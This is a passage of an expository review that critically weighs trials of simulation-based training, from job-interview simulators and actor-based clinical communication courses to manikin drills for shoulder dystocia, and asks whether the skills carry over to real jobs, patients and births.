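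After adjustment for five other variables, the odds ratio for finding a job was 3.03, which was statistically significant, but there are reasons to distrust it. The researchers had dropped previous employment and cognitive ability from the model because neither predicted employment in this sample. In the final model, people with drug or alcohol problems had more than three times the odds of finding work, and people who coped better with daily life had lower odds. These odd results suggest that the model was partly fitting chance patterns.

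The paper's most striking result concerns only half of the participants. The researchers planned to enroll people who had just joined the employment program, but too few signed up, so they admitted longer-standing clients as well. They later separated out the clients who had spent at least 90 days in the program without finding a job, or who had found one and lost it within 90 days. In this group, 13 of 25 trainees (52%) found work, compared with 4 of 21 others (19%). The simulator made no apparent difference among newer clients, as 10 of 29 trainees (34%) and 6 of 15 others (40%) found work.

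A subgroup analysis is *post hoc* when researchers decide on it after planning the trial, often after seeing the results. This is risky because researchers can divide people by age, sex, diagnosis or anything else, and some group will usually have done well by luck. If a program has no effect and researchers test ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

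A plausible explanation does little to rule out chance as the reason only one group benefited. Perhaps practice helped people who were still unemployed after three months because they were failing at interviews, while newcomers could find work without it. But if only the newcomers had benefited, one could have argued just as easily that the others faced obstacles that interview practice couldn't remove.

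This subgroup is more credible than most, because its definition came from earlier research and the change in recruitment gave the researchers an obvious reason to examine it. The result is still fragile. If one more of the 21 people in the comparison group had found a job, the p-value would have risen from 0.021 to 0.051. The claim that the simulator helped one group more than the other also requires a direct comparison of their gains, not just a significant result in only one group. The gains differ by 38 points, with an interval from about −1 to 78, which includes zero. The researchers say the finding needs replication, and for now it is best treated as an idea to test in the next trial.

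### The prison trial

The largest completed trial took place in two Michigan prisons, in a program that teaches men trades such as welding and carpentry before their release. Smith and his team randomly assigned 66 men to the simulator plus the program and 35 to the program alone. Six months after release, 82.3% of the simulator group and 73.5% of the comparison group had found a job. One strength of the trial is that the researchers checked employment against state records based on pay stubs. An earlier pilot with 44 men found similar rates, 82% and 69%.

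The 9-point difference was not significant, but after adjustment the odds ratio was 3.76. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 1.7 and a relative risk of 1.12. Some adjustment was reasonable, since the trainees had more previous arrests (an average of 7, versus 5). However, the model had 11 predictors, and only 20 of the 96 men it covered had failed to find a job. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten such cases per predictor, so the estimate could easily have been much lower or higher. The report's discussion section gives 80.6% versus 67.6% and an odds ratio of 3.23, which differ from the figures in its results section.

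The men averaged 91 out of 100 in the simulator. In mock interviews with the research team after training, they averaged 29 on a scale from 9 to 45, or about 3.2 out of 5 for each skill. They had still improved more than the comparison group (d = 0.60), but their simulator scores alone would have made them look nearly perfect.

The University of Michigan's *Online job interview simulator improves prospects for people returning from incarceration* (2025) says that the training "can be a game-changer" and that many trainees found jobs. It does not mention that almost three quarters of the comparison group also found jobs.

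### Weighing the trials together

| Participants | Outcome | Simulator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness, 2015 | Job offer | 20 of 39 (51%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Autistic adults, 2015 | Job or volunteer position | 8 of 15 (53%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Autistic students, 2021 | Competitive job | 12 of 48 (25%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |
| Supported employment, 2022 | Competitive job | 23 of 54 (43%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
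| Prisoners, 2025 | Competitive job | 51 of 62 (82%) | 25 of 34 (74%) |

Only the 2021 result is clearly significant without adjustment, but all five differences favor the simulator. Roughly pooling the raw counts from the three larger trials gives a gain of about 15 percentage points (interval 5 to 25). Counting jobs of any kind for the autistic students lowers the gain to 12 points (interval about 0 to 23). The simulator probably helps some people find work, but by much less than odds ratios of 3 to 10 suggest.

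The 2022 and 2025 trials used lenient statistical tests. The tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for a benefit, which halves the p-value when the result is in the expected direction. The researchers justified this by arguing that earlier trials had already shown a benefit. But most medical trials use two-sided tests because a treatment can do harm, and the infant simulator trial at least raised the possibility that simulated practice can too. With two-sided tests, the p-values for the adjusted odds ratios would be about 0.054 instead of 0.027 in Chicago and 0.064 instead of 0.032 in the prisons, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

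In the 2015 follow-up, two authors also worked for the developer, SIMmersion, and owned shares in it, and a third had been its paid consultant. Shenk and colleagues note that the University of Michigan will receive royalties on sales of the training tool. Blinded raters and pay stubs limit how far such interests could bias the results, but the interests could still influence which variables the researchers adjusted for.

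The comparison groups got far less practice. In Chicago, 47% of the comparison group held at least one mock interview with their employment specialist, for an average of 24 minutes in total, while people who used the simulator spent almost three hours with Molly. The trial therefore cannot separate the benefit of the simulator from the benefit of practice in general. People who practiced only with a specialist found jobs at the same rate (40%) as those who practiced only with the simulator, though they were not randomly assigned to one or the other and only 15 people were in the specialist group. *Vocational Training in Virtual Environments for People With Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a systematic review, reports a similar pattern, with virtual training beating no training in all four comparisons but beating another form of training in only one of four.

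There has been little independent replication. *Interventions for improving employment outcomes for persons with autism spectrum disorders* (2021), another systematic review, found that only Smith's team had tested the simulator's effect on autistic people's employment. The Kessler Foundation's *Pilot study of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training (VR-JIT) for autistic adolescents* (2022) describes a pilot trial, led from New Jersey, that examined interview skills and whether the training could fit into a school curriculum. Mississippi State University's *Virtual Training to Improve Job Interview Skills* describes a project that will measure employment among blind and low-vision young people, but Smith and a longtime SIMmersion employee co-authored its first paper. Another University of Michigan trial, larger and with 200 planned participants, again compares the simulator with usual services,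 this time using the version for autistic students. It was due to finish in December 2026, according to the registry entry reproduced in Tundra Space's *Interview TIME*.

### Why interviews may suit a simulator

A job interview is short, and most of its questions are predictable. Nearly every interviewer asks about experience, strengths and gaps in employment, so a learner can prepare an answer at the keyboard and use it almost unchanged a month later. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the simulated and real interviews share many identical elements. Interview practice shares few elements with conversations with neighbors and landlords, which may explain why learners did not improve at those.

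The simulator's transcript also shows learners, line by line, which answers would put an interviewer off, something employers rarely tell rejected applicants. Its three levels let a nervous learner start with a friendly Molly. However, these trials tested the whole package, so they cannot separate the effects of feedback and repetition, which other experiments have tried to do.

The simulator's users choose their answers from a list, whereas a real applicant has to find the words. Many of the prisoners trained in crowded classrooms, so they clicked on their answers without saying them aloud. They still improved in spoken mock interviews, which suggests that they mainly learned what to say, such as asking about the work as well as the pay, rather than how to say it. Prison staff wanted learners to be able to give their own answers. An AI role-play partner would allow that, but its feedback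 would have to cover answers that no scriptwriter had checked.

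## Clinicians trained with actors and judged by real patients

Clinicians rehearse conversations about dying for their patients' benefit, so patients seem the natural judges of whether the practice worked. Between 2007 and 2013, J. Randall Curtis, a critical care physician at the University of Washington, and his colleagues ran a trial that relied on patients' ratings. They randomly assigned 391 internal medicine trainees and 81 nurse practitioner trainees at two American universities to either training with standardized patients (232 people) or their usual education (240). In the results, published in *JAMA* in 2013, seriously ill patients rated the trained clinicians' communication no better than the others', and the trained clinicians' patients had more symptoms of depression.

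### Better with actors, no better with patients

The training consisted of eight four-hour sessions. According to NEJM Clinician, these combined teaching, small-group discussion and practice with people who played patients and relatives. Topics included advance directives (a patient's instructions for future care), family conferences and whether to attempt resuscitation.

The trainees improved in their conversations with actors. *Interprofessional communication skills training for serious illness* (Bays, Engelberg and colleagues, 2014) compared audio recordings of 145 trainees talking to standardized patients in the first and last sessions. Scores rose on 8 of 11 behaviors used in giving bad news and expressing empathy. The group leaders were new to this kind of teaching, so the gains did not depend on a few gifted instructors. However, only 52% of the physicians and 14% of the nurse practitioners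 took part, and volunteers may learn more readily than their colleagues.

The researchers then sent questionnaires to seriously ill patients the trainees had looked after, and to the patients' families. They received 1,866 ratings from patients (a 44% response rate) and 936 from families (68%). Patients scored 17 aspects of communication from 0 to 10. The average was 6.5 after training and 6.3 without it, and the adjusted difference was 0.4 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9). For families the difference was 0.1 points (−0.8 to 1.0). Ratings of overall end-of-life care did not differ significantly either. The patients' results rule out an improvement of a full point, but half a point is still quite possible.

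In an interview with MedicalResearch.com, *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, Curtis said that patients who described their own health as poor did rate the trained clinicians' communication more highly. This encouraging exception makes sense, because the trainees had practiced conversations that a patient with stable heart failure may not need for years. But like the result for the subgroup of job seekers in Chicago, it comes from a trial whose overall result was not significant, so it needs to be tested in a separate trial.

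Curtis explained the overall result by saying that patients and families don't know what to expect from clinicians, so they may not notice an improvement. Alex Smith, a palliative care physician who reviewed the trial on the GeriPal blog, was not sure he believed this. The sickest patients are hard to square with Curtis's explanation, because they hadn't been taught to judge communication either, though they had probably met more doctors. Smith thought it more plausible that the training had made little difference to patients, that its effects had faded, or that talking to an actor is too unlike talking to a patient.

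### Why were patients more depressed?

Patients filled in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, with higher scores being worse. Patients of trained clinicians averaged 10.0, compared with 8.8 for patients of clinicians without the training. Adjustment nearly doubled this difference, from 1.2 points to 2.2 (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8), which is a reason for caution about the size of the difference.

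Curtis pointed out that the difference was smaller than the minimum that matters clinically on this scale. That is reassuring only if the change was spread evenly. An average rise of 2.2 points could also mean that 78 of every 100 patients scored the same and the other 22 scored 10 points higher.

Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the rise in depression. The researchers compared five main outcomes: communication and end-of-life care, each rated by both patients and families, and depression. The p-value for depression was 0.006, and multiplying it by five, a strict correction for the five comparisons, still gives 0.03. The missing questionnaires are a bigger concern, because more than half of the patients did not respond. If trained clinicians asked more about feelings, and this made unhappy patients slightly more willing to answer a survey about them, depression would appear to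 rise even if no one felt worse.

Alternatively, the trained clinicians may have talked more frankly about dying. Curtis thought that such discussions might leave patients sad, and some sadness may be acceptable when patients need the news in order to plan. Franker talk would also fit the better ratings from the sickest patients, who needed the conversation most urgently.

Frank talk about death doesn't have to cause depression, however. The Serious Illness Care Program trains clinicians and gives them a written guide to end-of-life conversations. Advisory Board (2019) describes a randomized trial of the program with 91 oncologists and 278 patients who had advanced cancer. After 14 weeks, patients in the program had about half as much moderate-to-severe anxiety and depression as the control group, and their anxiety was still lower at 24 weeks.

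The remaining possible explanation is that clinicians used half-learned skills clumsily. The rise in depression was significantly greater among patients of interns (first-year residents), which Curtis took as a sign that the clinician's skill mattered. Smith suggested that the course had given interns "confidence and zeal to dive in, but not enough skill to be successful." He compared the quiet 15 minutes a trainee spends with an actor to an intern's morning after a night on call, when the pager goes off every three minutes and the intern has to leave the hospital by 11:30.

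The evidence on interns fits this explanation best but does not prove it. Interns might also have raised dying more often than their seniors did, or with patients who were less ready to discuss it. Recordings of real conversations could have distinguished between these possibilities, but the researchers recorded the trainees with actors and relied on questionnaires for the patients. Most plausibly, both explanations apply, and the course led interns to start difficult conversations that they lacked the time and experience to finish well. The oncologists in the Serious Illness Care Program, by contrast, were specialists who could presumably answer the questions that followed.

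*Reality check for simulation* (MacKee, 2013) quotes an editorial, published with the trial, that raised the possibility that end-of-life conversations "should be left to more senior physicians". Will Milford, who then chaired the Australian Medical Association's council of doctors in training, replied that senior physicians had to learn these skills at some point too. He favored apprenticeship, in which junior doctors watch their seniors and then try for themselves. Smith's hospital was planning something similar, in which observers would give residents feedback after each real family meeting until they were ready to lead one alone.

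### Cancer doctors on film in Britain

Eleven years before the *JAMA* report, a British trial found that practice with actors could change what doctors did with real patients. In *Efficacy of a Cancer Research UK communication skills training model for oncologists* (2002), researchers randomly assigned 160 cancer doctors from 34 centers to one of four groups. One group received written feedback on their consultations and then took a three-day course, one took only the course, one received only the feedback, and one received neither. The researchers filmed six to ten of each doctor's consultations before the training and again three months after it. In total, 2,407 patients took part.

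*Enduring impact of communication skills training* (Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues, 2003) describes the course in more detail. Doctors lived on site and worked in groups of three to five with a facilitator and a team of six actors, who also gave feedback while staying in role. Each doctor began by reviewing a film of a typical consultation from their own clinic. The doctors then chose the problems that troubled them most, role-played at least one with an actor, and discussed the video.

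Raters analysed two consultations of typical length per doctor, remark by remark. At three months, doctors who had taken the course expressed empathy 69% more often than those who had not, asked focused questions 34% more often, and responded appropriately to patients' cues, such as a hint of worry, 38% more often. They also asked 24% fewer leading questions ("You're not in pain, are you?"), though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). There was little evidence that written feedback helped, even though the feedback packs contained a detailed analysis of each doctor's own consultations, comments from patients and suggestions for improvement.

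Fallowfield and colleagues filmed 74 of the 80 trained doctors again a year later. The doctors had received no further training, but most of the gains had lasted. They asked about as many focused questions per consultation as before (4.63, compared with 4.79) and responded appropriately to 54% of cues, compared with 58%. They also summarized information more often. Interruptions, which were already rare, fell by 81%, from 32 to 6 in roughly 148 consultations.

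Spoken empathy was the exception, falling from 3.22 expressions per consultation to 1.49. If trained doctors had been 69% ahead at three months, their untrained colleagues must have averaged about 1.9. On that rough calculation, the trained doctors ended up expressing no more empathy in words than doctors who had never taken the course. The researchers watched the films of the doctors whose empathy had declined most and saw them nodding, touching patients and letting them talk. These gestures may have replaced spoken empathy, but the researchers looked for them only after finding the decline, and their scoring system did not measure them extensively.

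By then the control doctors had also been offered the course, so the follow-up compares the trained doctors only with their own earlier performance. Other changes in the clinics over the year could have contributed to the gains or hidden some losses. Lesley Fallowfield designed the study and helped teach the courses, but the raters did not know the doctors' earlier scores, and independent statisticians analyzed the results.

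*Factors affecting patient and clinician satisfaction with the clinical consultation* reports that the course had a positive but non-significant effect on patients' satisfaction. How patients felt about the wait to see the doctor mattered more than anything else the researchers examined. After a long wait, a patient may not give the doctor much credit for a well-phrased question, even if it helps the doctor discover a symptom.

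### Residents on Belgian ward rounds

A Belgian trial did find that patients were more satisfied. Liénard, Merckaert and colleagues (2010), in *Transfer of Communication Skills to the Workplace during Clinical Rounds*, randomly assigned residents to a waitlist or to a program with 30 hours on communication and 10 on managing stress, then recorded them on their rounds. The program's residents practiced through role-play in groups of up to seven, apparently without actors, using set cases and problems from their own wards.

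The program was designed to encourage transfer. Its sessions were spread over eight months so that residents could try out skills between them. Residents began each session by discussing how they had used the previous lessons at work, and the trainers ended it by encouraging them to test the new ones. In terms of Baldwin and Ford's model, the trainers were trying to provide some of the support that a workplace might not.

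After each visit, patients marked their satisfaction with the resident's communication on a 10-centimeter line, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. Because patients tend to praise their doctors, the line ran from "poorly satisfied" to "extremely satisfied" to spread out the favorable answers. The two groups started with similar medians, 88 and 89. After training, the median was 92 for the trained residents and 88 for those on the waitlist. The difference was small and barely significant (p = 0.046), and nearly all the patients were already content.

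The evidence from the recordings is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that trained residents used 17% more "assessment utterances", meaning questions, with an interval from 2% to 34%. But that figure covers only the questions that the software could not classify. No type of question it could recognize, such as open questions, increased significantly. Questions overall also increased by 17%, but the interval ran from a 6% decrease to a 46% increase. What patients talked about also did not change measurably.

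Liénard and colleagues also found that residents who attended more hours of training expressed more empathy, by 15% per hour. But both groups averaged only about 0.1 empathetic remarks per visit. The researchers analyzed one visit per resident, so the 46 visits by trained residents can have contained no more than about half a dozen such remarks, which makes the trend fragile. The researchers also didn't assign residents to attend more or fewer hours, and those who attended most may have cared more about communication from the start.

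Because of their workload, trained residents completed on average only 17 of the 30 hours on communication. The analysis included 88 of the 113 residents who signed up. It excluded anyone in the training group who had attended less than an hour of communication training, so it was not a full intention-to-treat analysis. The researchers called the transfer limited. But visits lasted only about seven minutes, which left little room for a large change, and one well-timed question could still be useful.

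### What Cochrane found for clinicians and for patients

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled trials like these for cancer care. Its 2018 review, *Do courses aimed at improving the way healthcare professionals communicate*, covers 17 randomized trials with 1,240 doctors, nurses and other professionals. Ten of the trials had data that the reviewers could pool.

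The results below are standardized differences, which can be read like Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Effect of training (95% interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians show empathy | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32) | Moderate |
| Clinicians ask open questions | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | Very low |
| Clinicians give facts only | −0.26 (−0.51 to −0.01) | Low |
| Clinicians draw out concerns | No difference shown | Moderate |
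| Clinicians give appropriate information | No difference shown | Moderate |
| Patients are satisfied or notice better communication | No difference shown | Very low |

Training has small effects on behavior. With a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, the average trained clinician would show more empathy than about 57% of untrained ones, where 50% would mean no effect. The trials measured behavior with a mixture of real and simulated patients, so these figures are not purely evidence of transfer to real patients.

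The reviewers found no evidence that the training improved patients' mental health, physical health or satisfaction. "Very low" certainty means that the trials provide little evidence either way, so both benefit and harm remain possible. The 2013 version of the review, which the Oncology Nursing Society summarizes, included two trials that measured patients' anxiety. Anxiety fell in both groups, but significantly more in the control group (a difference of 0.4, from 169 people). A single trial found no effect on depression. By 2018 the reviewers considered the effect on anxiety very uncertain, which seems right given so little data. Still, the anxiety result and Curtis's depression result both favored the control group, so future trials should measure patients' mood to check whether the training harms it.

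One reason for the uncertainty is that researchers seldom measure how the training affects patients. *Training surgeons to optimize communication and symptom management*, a systematic review, found 45 studies that reported on surgeons' palliative communication skills. In 25 of them, researchers asked whether participants valued the training, and participants consistently did. Only seven studies reported any patient outcomes. More trials are on the way. *All providers Better Communication Skills (ABCs) program* (Seow, Arora and colleagues), published in November 2025, is the protocol for one that includes clinicians from several professions.

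### Therapists and their clients

Research on therapists has an advantage over most of these trials because supervisors often listen to recorded sessions. Much of this research concerns motivational interviewing, a counseling style in which the therapist draws out a client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The method is common in addiction treatment, where lecturing people tends to make them defend their habits.

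In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (2004), Miller, Yahne and colleagues randomly assigned 140 licensed addiction professionals to five groups. One group attended only a workshop. Three others attended the workshop and then received feedback on their recorded work, individual coaching, or both. The fifth group taught themselves while on a waitlist. The researchers scored tapes of the clinicians' practice from before the training, just after it, and 4, 8 and 12 months later.

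All four trained groups improved more than the waitlist, and those who received feedback or coaching became more proficient than those who attended only the workshop. Clinicians' ratings of their own skill were unrelated to their scores on recorded sessions, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings as a measure of training outcomes. Later research on motivational interviewing training similarly suggests that a short workshop usually does little to change clinicians' daily work, and that lasting change tends to follow repeated sessions, supervision and feedback on recordings.

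It is harder to establish whether the clients changed. Researchers can judge from a tape how well a therapist listened, but not whether the client drank less in the following months. Comparing the clients of skilled and unskilled therapists can also mislead, because clients affect how skilled a therapist appears. Imel, Baer and Martino examined how therapists' performance varied from client to client in a trial of motivational enhancement therapy, a short treatment based on the same method. The severity of a client's addiction at the start made no consistent difference, but the client's motivation at the beginning of a session and frequency of drug or alcohol use during treatment both predicted how well the therapist followed the method. If motivated clients make therapists look good and also tend to recover, skill and recovery will be correlated even if skill has no effect on recovery. Researchers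 can avoid this problem by randomly assigning therapists to training and then tracking their clients' recovery as well as rating the tapes.

The same finding limits what a score with an actor can predict. Scores are fair to compare because a standardized patient shows every therapist the same degree of motivation. But doing well with a mildly reluctant actor doesn't show that a therapist would do well with a client ordered by a court to attend.

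### Does a good score with an actor predict a good consultation?

At first sight, two sources suggest that clinicians perform about as well with real patients as with actors. *Teaching communication skills in clinical settings* (Carvalho, Pais and colleagues, 2014) followed 45 Portuguese doctors, nurses and other professionals through a nine-month course. In interviews with actors, they completed about a third of a 25-item checklist before the course and about two thirds three months into it. From then on they also recorded interviews with real patients, scoring 72%, 70% and 71% at three points in the course, compared with 65%, 71% and 66% with actors.

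But nobody recorded the professionals with real patients before the course, so they might have done just as well without it. They also made the recordings themselves, knowing the interviews counted toward their grades, and the course's teachers marked them. The scores show what people can do with a real patient when they are trying to impress an examiner, which may differ from what they do in everyday work.

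Hilaire (2013), in *The Need for Communication Skills Training in Oncology*, summarizes a meta-analysis by Barth and Lannen (2011) of 13 controlled studies in cancer care. Compared with no training, courses improved communication by 0.54 standard deviations (interval 0.27 to 0.81), and the effect did not differ between studies that tested clinicians with simulated patients and those that used real ones. Hilaire's conclusion that clinicians can easily apply their training in the clinic is too strong, because a comparison based on only 13 studies of different courses could have missed a sizable difference between results with simulated and real patients.

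Even similar averages would not prove much about individuals. If ten nurses averaged 70% with an actor and 70% with patients, the five best with the actor could still be the five worst with patients. A hospital that wants to use scores with an actor to decide who is ready to break bad news needs to know how closely each person's two scores agree, and neither the Portuguese study nor the meta-analysis provides that.

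### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Training | Support after or between sessions | Behavior with real patients or clients | Patients' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trainees, 2013 | 32 hours, actors | None | Not recorded | Communication no better, more depression |
| British cancer doctors, 2002 | 3 days, actors | None | More empathy and better questions | Small, non-significant gain in satisfaction |
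| Belgian residents, 2010 | Up to 40 hours, role-play | Discussion of real cases over 8 months | Slightly more questions of one kind | Slightly more satisfied |
| US addiction professionals, 2004 | Workshop | None, feedback, coaching or both | Greater skill, most with feedback or coaching | Not part of the recordings |

Training hours do not explain the pattern. Curtis's trainees had 32 hours, while the British doctors changed their behavior after three days and the Belgian residents attended an average of 25 hours, including the sessions on stress.

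Differences in experience may better explain both the poorer results in Curtis's American trial and the concentration of depression among the interns' patients. Most of the British doctors in Fallowfield and colleagues' follow-up were consultants, the most senior grade in British hospitals. They already knew the medicine, ran their own clinics and arrived with a problem they wanted to solve. Most of Curtis's residents were interns, who were learning the rest of the job at the same time. Only 20% of the trained Belgian residents were in their first year.

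The delay after training may also have affected the results. The American researchers collected questionnaires for up to ten months after the training and listed the gap as a limitation. Ronald Epstein had a similar worry about his trial of communication training in cancer care. As Imaging Technology News (2016) reports, the training took place only once, at no particular point in the patients' illness, and its effects may have worn off as the cancer progressed. But the British doctors kept most of their new habits for more than a year, so skills do not have to fade that quickly. Perhaps the doctors who saw patients in clinic every week kept practicing what they had learned, while the interns had fewer chances.

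The main evidence for coaching after the course comes from Miller and colleagues, who assigned it at random. The British results show that experienced doctors can manage without it. Hospitals may also find it hard to provide. In *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education*, a trial with 149 residents, 96% of those assigned to the training completed a workshop, but only 42% of these completed the bedside feedback session that followed. The residents improved substantially with standardized patients, but this result doesn't show whether they also improved with real patients on the wards.

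The choice of measure probably explains the differing results better than any of these differences. The British researchers measured both clinicians' behavior and patients' satisfaction, and found a clear change only in behavior, so their trial would have looked like a failure if they had relied on patients' ratings alone. In an earlier study by Hulsman and colleagues (2002), listed in *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, raters likewise thought that physicians performed better after training, but patients were no more satisfied. Curtis and colleagues relied on questionnaires from patients and their families. They might have seen much the same improvement as in Britain if they had filmed the trainees at work.

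So the American result is weak evidence that the skills failed to carry over from training to real patients. It is better evidence that any change in technique made little difference to how most patients felt about their care, which depends on many things besides a doctor's manner, including the diagnosis, the pain and the wait. Patients' ratings may be too insensitive to detect better questioning, but the depression scores are harder to dismiss, because depression matters whether or not patients can judge technique.

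## Manikin training and hospital records

When a skill is physical, researchers can look for its effects in records that hospitals already keep, and those records cover almost everyone. Patients may not notice that a doctor has started asking better questions, but an injury to a newborn's arm normally goes into the notes regardless of the mother's opinion of the staff. In a Scottish trial of maternity training, 99.2% of births had the score the researchers needed, whereas more than half of the patients in Curtis's trial did not return their questionnaires.

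Maternity teams rehearse many emergencies on manikins, including shoulder dystocia. It is a good test of whether the skills transfer to real births because the right response is well defined and the main injury is easy to count.

### Freeing a stuck shoulder

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is born but a shoulder, usually the front one, catches behind the mother's pubic bone. According to *Shoulder Dystocia* (2012), a guideline from Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, the largest studies found it in 0.58% to 0.70% of vaginal births. At that rate, a midwife who attends 40 births a year would see a case about once every four years.

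Staff can be tempted to pull on the baby's head, but pulling hard, especially downward, can tear the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that runs from the neck into the arm. Between 2.3% and 16% of these births result in a nerve injury, though fewer than one injury in ten is permanent. Delay is also dangerous because the baby may run short of oxygen, and the risk of brain damage climbs after roughly five minutes.

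Staff rehearse a sequence. Someone calls for help and tells the arriving team, "this is shoulder dystocia." The woman stops pushing and lies flat, and two assistants bend her legs back until her thighs rest on her abdomen. This step, called McRoberts' maneuver, straightens the lower spine and rotates the pelvis toward her head, which makes more room for the shoulder. The midwife or doctor then pulls in line with the baby's spine, no harder than in a normal birth. Reported success rates for the maneuver are as high as 90%. If the shoulder stays stuck, an assistant presses just above the pubic bone to push it toward the baby's chest. If that fails, someone reaches inside to turn the baby or bring out the rear arm, or the woman moves onto her hands and knees.

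### Before and after in Bristol

In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced a one-day course later known as PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training). Midwives, obstetricians and anesthetists train together, including 30 minutes of practice on shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results. According to the American review *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, injuries fell from 9.3% of shoulder dystocia cases before the training to 2.3% afterwards (relative risk 0.25, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.57).

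*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, 2016) follows the hospital for 12 years after training began. It puts the starting rate of nerve injury at 7.4%, lower than the earlier figure, perhaps because the earlier count included other injuries. The table combines the 2016 paper's counts with the birth totals from *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025), a review by doctors who use the course at their own hospital in Germany.

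| Period | Cases with a recognized maneuver | Nerve injuries | Cases as a share of births | Nerve injuries per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99, before training | 46.3% | 24 in 324 cases | 2.0% | 1.51 |
| 2001–04 | 92% | 6 in 262 cases | 2.0% | 0.46 |
| 2009–12 | 99.8% | 7 in 562 cases | 3.3% | 0.41 |

This is strong evidence for a before-and-after study. Staff did more of what they had practiced, and injuries fell at the same time. Diagnoses were just as common in 2001–04 as before the training, and injuries per 1,000 births had already fallen by about two thirds. The drop in injuries per case is therefore unlikely to come from staff diagnosing milder cases, which would lower that rate without any benefit to babies. In the last period, no baby had a nerve injury that lasted more than a year. The figures for maneuvers are less reliable, because the course may also have taught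 staff to record McRoberts' maneuver when they used it.

Another maternity unit had the opposite experience. *Management of shoulder dystocia* (MacKenzie et al., 2007) examined 79,781 vaginal births between 1991 and 2005, of which 514 involved shoulder dystocia. Staff used McRoberts' maneuver in 3% of cases in the first five years and 91% in the last five. Yet shoulder dystocia, nerve injuries and oxygen shortage in newborns all became more common. The study tracked use of the maneuver and did not evaluate a course, so it can't show that simulation failed, but it does show that a team can adopt the recommended maneuver without injuries falling. Perhaps staff put the mother in the right position and still pulled too hard, or perhaps the babies were getting bigger. Changes in factors like these can also lower a hospital's injury rate.

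### Two trials that randomized maternity units

Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, report on the Dutch TOSTI trial, which randomly assigned 12 obstetric units to a day of team training at a simulation center and 12 to no such training. The course concentrated on teamwork, and 471 professionals took it. The researchers then followed 28,657 women for a year. The primary outcome was whether a birth involved any of the following complications: severe bleeding, injury from shoulder dystocia, seizures caused by high blood pressure, brain injury from lack of oxygen, or a low Apgar score (a rating from 0 to 10 of a newborn's condition a few minutes after birth). The odds ratio was 1.0 (0.80 to 1.3), so the training made no detectable difference to complications as a whole.

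Among TOSTI's secondary findings, the odds of injury from shoulder dystocia were half as high in the trained units (0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99), but the odds that a woman needed invasive treatment for severe bleeding were 2.2 times as high (1.2 to 3.9). The researchers later argued that the course had encouraged such treatment, so the increase reflected a change in practice rather than worse health. They then left severe bleeding out of the composite they used to calculate cost-effectiveness. Quicker treatment may explain some of the increase, but the treatments included hysterectomy, and the researchers chose to exclude severe bleeding after seeing the result. Because both findings are secondary, the increase in invasive treatment deserves as much weight as the reduction in injuries.

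THISTLE tested PROMPT in 12 Scottish maternity units. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit gets the training but starts at a randomly assigned time, so units that have begun can be compared with units still waiting. In *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2020) found that the primary outcome, the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes, rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. Adjusting for the trend over time turned this increase into a possible reduction (odds ratio 0.79, 0.63 to 1.01), which suggests that rates were rising anyway.

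That was the intention-to-treat result, based on the dates when units should have started. Some began early, others late, and two never began. When the researchers used the actual dates, the odds ratio was 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22). This weakens the case for a benefit. Counting untrained units as trained should normally hide part of a real effect, so correcting the dates should have made the effect look larger, but it disappeared. The corrected analysis also has a weakness, because units that chose to start early may have differed from those that delayed.

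Papageorgiou and colleagues list THISTLE among studies with worsened outcomes, which is too harsh given the adjusted results. The lack of benefit also can't be explained by researchers' hostility to the course, since the trial's protocol, *THISTLE* (2017), shows that the research team included staff from Southmead and from the charity behind PROMPT.

### Why single hospitals look better than trials

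A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of training from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. At Southmead, those other effects could be large. *How to be a very safe maternity unit* (Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues, 2019) draws on about 143 hours of observation in the unit. It describes midwives and doctors who settled disagreements by discussion, and staff who constantly checked the unit's own figures. A midwife recalled a senior doctor who walked in on a hemorrhage, saw that the team was coping, and went to comfort the father, who was shaking in the corner. Liberati and colleagues concluded that PROMPT and this culture had shaped each other, so a hospital that buys the course gets only part of what Southmead had.

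The way staff record shoulder dystocia also changes. *Posterior arm delivery versus the shoulder shrug maneuver in shoulder dystocia management* reports that estimates of its frequency range from 0.5% to more than 10% of births, largely because definitions differ. Wagner, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions to decrease complications after shoulder dystocia*, pooled 16 before-and-after studies with 428,552 deliveries. Nerve injuries fell from 12.1% to 5.7% of shoulder dystocia cases, but diagnoses rose from 1.2% to 1.7% of vaginal births. If all the additional cases were mild and the number of injuries had stayed the same, the injury rate per case would still have fallen to about 8.5%. By that rough calculation, extra diagnoses could account for over half of the apparent improvement. Cesarean deliveries also seem to have become more common, which would prevent some injuries without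 any improvement in manual skill.

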